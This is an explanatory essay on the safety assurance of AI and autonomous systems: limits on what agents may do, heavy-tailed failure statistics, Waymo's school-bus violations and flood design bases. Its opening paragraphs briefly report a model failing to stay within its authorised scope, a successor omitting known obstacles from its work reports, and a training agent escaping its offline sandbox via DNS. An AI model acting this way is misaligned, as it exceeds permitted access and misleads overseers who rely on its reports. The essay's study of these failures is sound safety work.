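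Developers often use the intrinsic kind, because an agent needs wide access to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of "Obeying Restrictions" under alignment, alongside tests of whether the model deceives users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a principle about controlling side effects. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved this principle from the highest level of instruction to one that users can explicitly override.

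In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters story that Mediafax relayed in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The new model performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so it does not show how far OpenAI has fixed the scope problem. The omissions are also a concern for users who rely on an agent's report to check that it stayed within bounds.

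Limits outside the model can fail too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. But engineers can repair a network filter more directly than a model's tendency to exceed its instructions, because they can find the gap, close it and test that it stays closed.

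Even an action limit that works perfectly may permit too much. An agent allowed to read customer files and send email can email the files to a stranger, although each permission is reasonable on its own. The landing camera's box of heights and widths had the same fault. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences of ten steps, and a list of approved tools permits them all. Engineers can forbid only the combinations they have thought of, for example by blocking external email once the agent has opened a customer file.

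Action limits also do little if the harm comes from the answer itself. A chatbot with no tools can still tell a parent to give a child too much medicine.

### How narrow to draw the envelope

A narrow envelope makes testing manageable. Suppose a company can run 10,000 test conversations. If its assistant answers only questions about parental leave, testers can try every policy rule many times in different wordings. An assistant with a thousand uses would get only ten conversations per use. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general release individually, and suggest that developers may have to make safety cases for specific applications.

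The company that deploys a model often knows the job well enough to write such an envelope, but it has little evidence about the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. Even a company that did its own tests might not be able to rely on them for long because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier can update the model without notice.

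The basic argument against narrow envelopes is that a list of approved uses makes a general-purpose model less valuable. Such a model is valuable because its owner does not have to decide in advance what it is for. Buhl and colleagues accept this, and think that, as far as assurance allows, a wider scope serves both developers and society because people can use the system for more beneficial things.

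OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6.2 show that narrowing a model's operating envelope can block legitimate work. Infobae reported that the company tightened its default limits on higher-risk cybersecurity requests and acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws. OpenAI also acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity tasks that it permits. A request to find a flaw in a browser may read the same whether the sender wants to repair the browser or break into it, so a content limit strict enough to stop attackers will often stop defenders too. Verifying researchers' identities would exclude fewer of them, but it could not establish what they will do with the answer.

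Users also find uses that nobody planned. Employees may start asking a parental-leave assistant about visas, and then about a dispute with their manager. They log in as before and the assistant uses the same tools, so limits on context or actions don't detect the change. The company can state that such questions are excluded, but Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may also need to explain how the developer will prevent excluded uses. Preventing them is difficult when the boundary depends on meaning. "What does a melanoma look like?" is a request for general information, and "Does this mole look like one?" is a request for a diagnosis, but a worried person may ask the first question to diagnose their own mole.

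For many products, the best compromise is probably to keep the permitted actions narrow and let the range of uses grow as evidence comes in. If the parental-leave assistant can only read the company's policies, it may give bad advice about a visa application but cannot submit one. Limiting its actions doesn't prevent the bad advice, so the company still needs to know how often the assistant gets unusual questions wrong, including ones its testers never thought to ask.

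## Heavy tails and the inputs nobody has seen yet

Each unusual question that a parental-leave assistant gets wrong may come up only once in a million conversations. Whether the company can ignore such questions depends on how many different ones there are. If there are ten, about one conversation in 100,000 will contain one. If there are 100,000, about one in ten will, and the testers will have tried few of them. Rare inputs that together come up often form a heavy tail, which Koopman also expects in driving.

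### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its common values. Statisticians describe it with the survival function, P(X > x), which is the probability that a quantity X exceeds a value x. A tail is heavy if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The standard example is a power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

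Suppose obstructions delay a robotaxi by two minutes on average. The delays might follow an exponential distribution, with P(X > x) = e^(−x/2), or a power law with a tail index of 2 and a minimum delay of one minute, with P(X > x) = x^(−2).

| Delay longer than | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 40 minutes | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |

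The two probabilities are close at ten minutes. Beyond that, each doubling of the delay divides the power-law probability by four and squares the exponential one.

These power-law delays are heavy-tailed in magnitude, because a few of them are enormous. Engineers also use the term for heavy-tailed variety, where there are very many kinds of event, each kind is rare, and no event has to be large. In a list of the kinds from most common to rarest, the tail is the far end, and it is heavy if the kinds there are together frequent enough to matter.

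The two senses of a heavy tail, magnitude and variety, are easy to confuse. Koopman's comparison of severe crashes to lottery prizes is about magnitude. Data on a million tickets will probably include no prize of $1 million or more, but the lottery publishes all its prizes, so people can know that the largest one exists without seeing it in the data. Koopman's examples from the road are about variety. Residents reserve parking spaces with chairs, and students run across a busy street from the bus a few minutes before class. Nobody publishes a full list of such situations. The remedies also differ, because a higher wall protects a town against a larger flood, but a car's designers have no single quantity they can raise to protect it against variety.

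### Two fleets with the same failure rate

A surprise is a kind of input that a system mishandles and that its developers had not encountered when testing began. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses an example to show why the number of such kinds matters. If a company wants evidence that its cars have a critical mishap no more than once in 100 million miles, Koopman suggests testing for three to ten times that distance. Ten times is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

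Suppose the cars meet a surprise once per million miles, or about 1,000 times during the test. There might be 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000, all equally common.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Expected appearances of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
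| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind they saw | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The lower rows follow from a single formula. If appearances are independent, a kind that occurs at rate λ per mile has probability e^(−λT) of not appearing in T miles. With 100 kinds, λT is 10 and the probability is about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 kinds, λT is 0.01 and the probability is 99%. The engineers then make nearly ten times as many repairs as they do with 100 kinds, but gain almost nothing from them.

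### What the repeats reveal

Both cases produce about 1,000 surprises, but the engineers can tell the cases apart by counting how often each kind of surprise appears. If there are 100 kinds, each appears about ten times, but if there are 100,000, about 990 of the 995 observed kinds appear exactly once.

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, by the number of all surprises observed, n:

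unseen share ≈ N₁ / n

To see why this works, let λ_i be the rate of kind i. The unseen rate, which is the combined frequency of all kinds that have not yet appeared, has an expected value after T miles of

U(T) = Σ λ_i e^(−λ_i T)

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ λ_i T e^(−λ_i T), which is T times U(T). So N₁/T estimates the unseen rate, and dividing it by the overall rate of surprises, n/T, gives an estimate of the unseen share. The engineers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is for either estimate.

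For 100,000 kinds, the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%. For 100 kinds, the expected N₁ is 0.045, which gives about 0.005%. Because N₁ has to be a whole number, the engineers would usually see no singletons and get an estimate of zero, which they should read as "very small".

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the engineers sort surprises into kinds. It is 100% if they treat every time and place as different, because each kind then appears only once, and zero if they file everything under "obstacle". It is probably most useful to count two surprises as the same kind if the same fix would remove both, but engineers may not know whether it would until they have tried it.

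Testers who keep checking the estimate can also mislead themselves. If the first two surprises are of the same kind, N₁ is zero, and a team could stop there. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the unseen share that stays valid whenever the team stops, even if the results so far influence that decision. This suits developers who audit a new model on a stream of user conversations and must decide when to stop. The bound covers the total probability of all unseen failures. A bound on only the most probable one would help little with 100,000 kinds, since each occurs once in 100 billion miles but together they cause a surprise about every million miles.

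A kind of input that has already appeared may still have too few examples for a network to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore sets a minimum amount of data for each condition and estimates how often a deployed system will encounter conditions with less data than that.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without an equipment fault, calls for developers to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios and suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk. But it gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are, as Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*. Good-Turing estimation would at least estimate the probability of the unseen ones, provided that the test miles resemble those the cars will drive later.

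### When some surprises are commoner than others

Koopman's two cases are extremes, because real surprises are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose instead that the i-th kind on the list has a rate of

λ_i = c i^(−s), with s > 1

A smaller s means that more of the total lies far down the list. After T miles, the engineers have probably seen the kinds for which λ_i T is above 1 and missed most of the others. The boundary falls at kind number m, where c m^(−s) T = 1, so m = (cT)^(1/s). Adding up the rates beyond m gives approximately

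U(T) ≈ c m^(1−s) / (s − 1)

and substituting for m gives

U(T) ∝ T^(−(s−1)/s)

At s = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much testing cuts the unseen rate by a factor of only 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2.

| s | Cut in the unseen rate from ten times the testing | Testing needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 100 billion times as much |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 100 times as much |
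| 3 | 4.6 times | 32 times as much |

Early results can look much better than this. Suppose s = 1.5, the cars start at one surprise per million miles, and every fix works. The exact sum for U(T) then gives one surprise per 4.9 million miles after 100 million miles of testing, but only one per 10.6 million after a billion. By then the engineers have fixed about 140 kinds of surprise, two-thirds of which appeared only once. If every surprise led to a critical mishap, the company would need more than 800 billion miles of testing to reach its target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles.

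### The ceiling argument

Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. Developers often drive the car until it fails, fix the fault and drive again. A heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way, according to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, which summarises Koopman's position paper.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and ten billion miles of simulation based on that data. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. The simulation draws on the same recordings, so it could lack the event too. If there are many such events, together they could occur more often than once per 100 million miles after deployment, so the developer might have no failures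 in testing and still miss its target.

The arithmetic assumes that the tail is heavy, that each fix works and removes only one kind of surprise, and that no new kinds arise. Testing can achieve more than Koopman's harder case allows if the tail is lighter or if one fix removes several kinds of surprise. It achieves less if fixes fail or new kinds of surprise arise.

### Evidence for a heavy tail

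Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things combine in many ways. For example, a hundred common street features form 161,700 combinations of three. Most will be harmless, but a developer can't check them all to find the ones that aren't.

The measurements that come closest are of magnitude. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, used recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration and how much it would vary, and they divided each prediction error by the standard deviation that the network had predicted. If δ is the share of errors larger than σ, their curve is

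δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, sets the weight of the tail. For large σ this is a power law with a tail index of −1/k. The curve fitted closely, with an average R² of about 0.97. A normal (bell-shaped) curve underestimated the frequency of errors beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average.

That factor exaggerates how heavy the tail is. In the Waymo data, the fitted curve puts about 3% of errors beyond five predicted standard deviations. Errors that large are so common that the network probably predicted too little variation. A normal curve as wide as the fitted one would put 1.6% there, about half as much, although the gap would grow further out. The tail index also varies widely between datasets, from about 1.2 to about 67, and a tail with an index of 67 is almost exponential.

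The work is useful for simulation, because a simulator that draws other drivers' behaviour from a normal distribution will generate too few violent manoeuvres. But the work measures how sharply vehicles speed up and slow down, so it can't show whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000.

### How much one fix repairs

The main argument against the ceiling is that learned systems generalise. A hand-written rule for a llama on the road covers only llamas, whereas a network trained on cows, horses and llamas may also stop for a camel. Similarly, more training examples of yellow clothing might have helped the perception system of Koopman's team detect both a pedestrian in a raincoat and a construction worker in a vest.

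Generalisation can make a large difference in Koopman's harder case, for example if each of the 995 fixes removes several kinds picked at random from the 100,000.

| Kinds removed by each fix | Miles per surprise afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | About 22 billion |

Removing ten kinds with each fix hardly helps, but removing a thousand with each fix works as well as if there had been only 100 kinds to begin with. If engineers define a kind as whatever one fix removes, the dispute over generalisation becomes a question of how many kinds there are, which Good-Turing estimation can help to answer.

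Fixes may not be so broad. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn of the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. If engineers rerun a simulation and repair the software until it passes, they remove the faults that this simulation can find, but the remaining faults may involve situations only slightly different from the tested ones. According to the summary of the ceiling paper, developers will benefit from using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situation, but this probably won't be enough on its own, and cars should also detect that they have met a surprise.

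### Retraining for school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, Texas, is a good test of whether fixes work. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until the signals stop. Waymo's software already included a feature to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo identified the cause in October and fixed all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

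The violations continued. On 20 November the school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, complained of five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter about the fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, to which Waymo brought two cars. Waymo told The Independent that the work included collecting data on light patterns. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March the district had issued 25 tickets since August.

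Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since the district's cameras still record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people. But a successful software fix should correct every car in the fleet, while a ticket corrects only one driver.

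Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report on the case as evidence that retraining may not work, and speculates that end-to-end learning is the reason. In an end-to-end system, one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, so engineers may struggle to find training data that will remove an unwanted behavior. The recall report, however, attributes the original fault to an interaction between a change in prediction and an older feature.

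A later violation had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The query would have been unnecessary if the car had recognised the signals with confidence, but this violation would still have happened even if the fix for the original fault had worked perfectly. Counting violations without sorting them by cause would therefore make this one look like the original fault recurring after its fix.

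The December session was also too short to show that the cars had improved. If they mishandled one bus in 1,000 and made 100 passes in four hours, the engineers had a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

On 9 November 2026 the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays but also several months of school, so later changes may well have worked.

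Failed fixes matter most when there are few kinds of surprise. With 100 kinds, perfect fixes would leave one surprise per 22 billion miles. If one fix in five fails, there is one surprise per 5 million miles until the engineers try again. With 100,000 kinds, failed fixes make almost no difference because even perfect fixes achieve little.

### New kinds of surprise

The school-bus fault first appeared after a software update, so no amount of driving with the earlier software could have revealed it. Koopman and Wagner think repeating a full road-test campaign before every update would probably be unaffordable. The world also changes, for example when a city introduces a new bus design or a company starts renting out a new kind of scooter.

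These changes limit how far the unseen rate can fall. Suppose updates and outside events create one new kind of surprise a month, and the fleet drives 10 million miles a month. In the long run, the fleet must discover new kinds about as often as they arise, so it will meet one about every 10 million miles, however long it has been driving. The rarity of each new kind doesn't change this long-run rate, because a rarer kind causes fewer surprises per mile but stays undiscovered for longer. A larger fleet in the same city would meet fewer new kinds per mile, but if the company grows by entering new cities, it will also meet new kinds there.

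### What fleet records show

A developer could test the ceiling argument by plotting the rate of first appearances against fleet mileage. The rate would stay almost flat with 100,000 equally common kinds and fall steeply with 100. At s = 1.5, it would fall by a factor of 2.2 for every tenfold increase in mileage.

Waymo's public claims compare its cars with human drivers. The company told The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human benchmarks. In January 2026, its chief safety officer said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than people, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. These are the company's own figures, but they are relevant to whether the cars should be on the road. They don't show whether the rate of new surprises is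 falling. The cars could crash less than human drivers and still face a heavy tail of surprises if most of those end in a blocked street or a traffic ticket.

Austin's records have similar limits. The Texas Tribune reports that the city has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic and ignored police directions. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, while the newspaper counted just under two dozen in federal data. Neither count gives a rate without the miles driven, and the gap between them suggests that the number of collisions recorded depends heavily on who counts them.

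A growing fleet can also encounter more new surprises each year even as each mile becomes safer. At s = 1.5, if a company's total and yearly mileage both grow tenfold, the unseen rate falls by a factor of 2.2, but new surprises per year rise by a factor of 4.6. Koopman attributes the recent concern about edge cases to this kind of expansion, with more cars driving more miles in more cities.

Koopman and Wagner accept that a company can't remove all this uncertainty before deployment. They would let it deploy if it has a reasonable expectation of safety, supported by sound engineering, and then investigates every incident and near miss instead of waiting for crashes to accumulate. This works best if near misses are much more common than crashes. If nine surprises in ten end in a near miss, a company that fixes each kind after its first appearance will discover about nine kinds in ten without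 a crash.

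## Design-basis methods and the limits of expected extremes

People who design flood walls and nuclear plants can't wait for failures and fix them one at a time, because a single failure may kill hundreds of people. They decide in advance which events the structure has to withstand and how large those events can be, and this is called its design basis. They deal with heavy-tailed magnitude, where a few events are enormous, rather than the variety of rare situations that a robotaxi meets. A heavy tail weakens their method too, although their task should be easier because a flood can be specified by its height and a wind by its speed.

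### Choosing the design event

Designers start with an exceedance frequency, which is how often they will accept an event larger than the one they design for. Klügel, who works at the Gösgen nuclear plant, writes in *Risk and Hazard Assessment of Extreme Natural Events for Critical Infrastructures* (2016) that the usual figure for wind at Swiss nuclear plants is once in 10,000 years. For flood defences, regulations usually recommend designing for events no rarer than once in 100 or 200 years, according to *The sword of Damocles of the impossible flood* (Montanari, Merz and Blöschl, 2024).

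Nobody has measured the wind for 10,000 years, so the designers have to extrapolate. They often take the largest value in each year and fit a curve to these annual maxima. The standard choice is the generalized extreme value distribution:

P(annual maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the position of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the weight of its tail. This form is used because, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent values settles into a fixed distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution has this form. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with tail index α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential, and a negative ξ means that event magnitudes have an upper limit.

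The designers then read off the return level x_T, which the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T in any one year:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

Suppose a river has μ = 100 and σ = 30, both in cubic metres per second. The return levels depend on ξ as follows.

| ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (bounded) | 154 | 190 | 212 |
| 0 (exponential) | 168 | 238 | 307 |
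| 0.2 (α = 5) | 185 | 326 | 547 |
| 0.4 (α = 2.5) | 209 | 497 | 1,213 |

A few decades of records are enough to check the 10-year level, where the highest figure is only about a third above the lowest. The designers need the 1,000-year level, which they can't check, and there the highest figure is nearly six times the lowest.

Annual maxima leave out the second-largest flood of a bad year, which may be larger than the worst flood of a quiet one. Designers can use more of the data by keeping every value above a threshold u and fitting the generalized Pareto distribution to the excess y:

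P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ has the same meaning as before. More data narrow the range of plausible values of ξ, but the extrapolation still depends on the value of ξ.

Finally, the designers add a margin. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule dating from 1971 starts from the most severe natural events recorded at the site and in its region. It then requires enough margin to allow for how short, sparse and inaccurate the record is.

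### What a return period promises

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening every year, including the year after the last one. The chance that at least one event exceeds the T-year level within T years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^T ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* argues that communities grow behind levees designed for the 100-year storm because the public mistakenly believes that no breach can happen for a century.

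An event that is rare at any one site can also be likely to happen at least once across many sites. A plant designed for a 10,000-year event has a 0.6% chance of facing a larger one during 60 years of operation. For 100 such plants with independent hazards, the chance that at least one does is 45%.

### How far a breach goes

These figures give the chance of a breach but not its size. Let L be the 1-in-1,000 level, so P(X > L) = 0.001, and consider only events that exceed L.

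If the tail is exponential, P(X > 2L) is the square of P(X > L), or one in a million. An event that breaches L therefore has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 2L. The mean overshoot, the average amount by which breaching events exceed L, is L/ln 1,000, or about 0.14L.

If the tail is a power law (also called a Pareto tail) with tail index α, then

P(X > 2L | X > L) = 2^(−α)

and, for α above 1,

mean overshoot = ∫ (L/x)^α dx from L to infinity = L/(α − 1)

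With α = 1.5, a breaching event has about a 35% chance of being more than twice as large as L. The mean overshoot is 2L, so the average breaching event is three times as large as the design event.

| Tail | Chance that a breach exceeds 2L | Mean overshoot | Exceedance frequency after a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1% | 0.14L | 1 in 32,000 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 12.5% | 0.5L | 1 in 3,400 |
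| Pareto, α = 2 | 25% | L | 1 in 2,300 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 35% | 2L | 1 in 1,800 |

The last column shows what happens if the designers build for 1.5L instead of L. The frequency of breaches falls thirtyfold if the tail is exponential, but by less than half if it is Pareto with α = 1.5.

For a Pareto tail, the chance that an input exceeding the design level L also exceeds 2L doesn't depend on L. Moving from the 1-in-1,000 level to the 1-in-10,000 level makes breaches ten times rarer, but those that still happen are as likely to exceed twice the new level as earlier breaches were to exceed twice the old one. At α = 1.5, the move requires a design level 4.6 times as high, compared with 1.3 times for an exponential tail.

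A few very large events dominate the mean, so it overstates the size of a typical breach. At α = 1.5, half of all breaches exceed L by less than 59%. A margin of 60% would contain about half of them, but the designers can't tell in advance whether it would contain the next one.

Real floods can have tails like this. In an editor's summary of work by Merz and others, Hall (2022) notes that long river records do not always fit an assumption common in statistical hydrology, that larger floods become exponentially less likely. Montanari and colleagues give three causes of heavy tails in floods. Most of a river's floods may come from ordinary rain fronts and a few from tropical cyclones. High rainfall can also coincide by chance with ground that sheds most of it. And once the soil is saturated, a little more rain can produce far more runoff, as happened on the Austrian river Kamp in 2002.

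### Estimating the tail from a few extremes

The overshoot depends on α, which designers have to estimate from the few largest events on record. The most popular method is the Hill estimator, described in *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011). It takes the k values above a threshold, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the threshold, and estimates α as the reciprocal of that average.

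Suppose the threshold is 100 and the values above it are 120, 150, 200 and 500. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average 0.72, so the estimate of α is 1.4 and the mean overshoot is 2.6 times the design level. Without the 500, the estimate rises to 2.3 and the mean overshoot falls to 0.75 times the design level, so a single event determines whether the problem appears moderate or severe.

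The estimate improves slowly with more data, because its standard error is roughly α/√k. With 20 extremes and a true α of 1.5, most estimates will fall between about 0.8 and 2.2. An estimate of 2.2 implies a mean overshoot of 0.8L, while an estimate of 1 or below implies an infinite one. Cooke and colleagues give a rule of thumb that k should be less than a tenth of the data, so 20 extremes would require more than 200 years of annual maxima.

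Even this assumes that the tail follows a clean power law. Cooke and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated samples from two distributions with a tail index of 1. It worked well on the Pareto sample. On the sample from a Burr distribution, which approaches a power law only gradually, the estimate varied so much with the threshold that a reader could not have recovered the true value. They also compared 5,000 draws from a Pareto distribution (α = 2) with 5,000 from a Weibull distribution whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law. When they summed the draws in groups, the two samples behaved much alike.

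An analyst may have good reason to discard a faulty reading, but a real extreme event is evidence about the tail, and often the best evidence available. Analysts may still exclude or discount such events because one large value can change the answer so much. The actuaries who set premiums for the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the results for 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, a weight of only 1% so that those losses would not overwhelm the earlier record. Legal Planet, citing Doug Kysar, reports that planners of the New Orleans flood defences left some historic hurricanes out of their calculations as outliers.

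### Fukushima, the Ahr and the American reactors

The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was "far more severe than the design basis", according to *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, written for the NRC (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011). The plant's owner, TEPCO, had done a probabilistic study of tsunamis, which according to Klügel classed such extreme scenarios as tolerable risks. Klügel blames decision rules of this kind, such as a cut-off at once in 10,000 years, for leaving very large events out of the design basis.

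Official maps failed in a similar way on the river Ahr in Germany, where a flood in July 2021 killed 134 people. In the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 67 of them died, the water covered seven times the area mapped for the 100-year flood and four times the area mapped for the official extreme scenario, which had a return period of 200 to 300 years. The corresponding ratios for the river's flow may differ.

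Regular measurements at Altenahr, upstream of the town, began in 1946. But historians and hydrologists have reconstructed earlier floods, and Montanari and colleagues report that the 1804 peak was very similar to the 2021 peak. Two such floods 217 years apart suggest a return period of very roughly one or two centuries. If that is right, the 2021 flood was no rarer than the official extreme scenario, and the map understated how large such a flood would be. Using a longer record would have helped more than setting a stricter exceedance frequency.

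How much floods beyond the design level contribute to average damage depends on the tail of the distribution. Montanari and colleagues cite an estimate that floods with return periods above 1,000 years contribute only about 1% of the total risk. If damage is proportional to magnitude and annual maxima follow a Pareto distribution, the share from these floods is 0.001^(1−1/α), which is 1% for α = 3 and 10% for α = 1.5. Average damage also doesn't reflect public alarm, which is far greater after one flood that kills 1,000 people than after 1,000 accidents that each kill one. Montanari and colleagues would therefore assess social risk separately from economic damage.

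Miller and colleagues found that the design bases of American reactors varied widely in quality, depending on when each plant got its licence. Some plants had never considered the largest flood that hydrologists thought possible at the site. Some neighbouring reactors at the same site had different design floods because engineers had calculated them at different times. Plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licensing basis, although the task force did not expect tsunamis to be their worst flood. Some plants relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls.

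The task force did not think American reactors were in immediate danger, and considered a sequence of events like Fukushima's unlikely in the United States. It still recommended that plants reassess their earthquake and flood hazards and then confirm them every ten years. These reviews would help with outdated records and inconsistent methods, but would not make the size of the next breach predictable.

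### Doubling the record at Gösgen

Klügel's proposed method avoids estimating α. It takes the largest event on record and assumes that the next record will have twice the energy. If that record is likely to come while the plant is still running, the method doubles the energy again and uses the record after that.

The Gösgen plant had 28 years of consistent wind data, with a record speed of 31.6 metres per second. Energy grows with the square of speed, so doubling the energy for each new record multiplies the speed by √2, which gives 44.7 metres per second for the next record and 63.2 for the one after. The plant was expected to run until about 2040, and Klügel thought the next record might come before then, so he chose 63.2. The conventional 10,000-year value was 43.2. Klügel's value represents more than twice the energy, but the plant's existing design already met it.

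The method relies on two claims about heavy tails. The first is that the ratio between successive records approaches 2 as data accumulate. The second is that after n observations, the next record has a 2/n chance of being at least double the old one, which is 2% after 100 observations.

Neither holds for a Pareto tail. A value that breaks the old record r has a chance P(X > 2r | X > r) = 2^(−α) of being more than double it. This is the overshoot calculation with r in place of L, and it does not depend on n, the length of the record. Klügel cites Cooke and Nieboer (2011), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, but his claim is inconsistent with their table. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1, the table gives a chance of one half after 10, 50 or 100 observations. For a normal distribution, the chance falls from 23% after 10 observations to 1% after 50 and 0.2% after 100. In the revised version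 of their work, 2/n is the chance that the latest of n observations is among the two largest. Klügel appears to have confused this with the chance that a new record is more than double the old one.

Records sometimes double. Hurricane Andrew cost $41.5 billion in 2011 prices and was the most expensive hurricane in US history until Katrina, which cost $91 billion. Cooke and colleagues estimated the chance of a doubling at 59% for US flood-insurance claims, 22% for crop-insurance claims and 9% for hospital bills. They warn that the estimates are inaccurate. The same method gave 11% for simulated exponential data, where the true chance approaches zero, so the 9% for hospital bills is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

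Klügel also treats a heavy tail as a direct consequence of extreme-value theory, but the theory allows ξ to be zero or negative too, and the Gösgen winds show little sign of a heavy tail. The four successive records were 27.6, 28.7, 29.0 and 31.6 metres per second, so the energy rose by 8%, 2% and 19%. If the energy had a Pareto tail, these ratios would suggest an α of about 11 and a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that a new record would have at least twice the energy of the previous one, although three ratios are too few for a firm estimate. The factor of two is therefore probably generous for wind at Gösgen. For a hazard with α = 1.5, more than a third of new records would be over twice the previous one.

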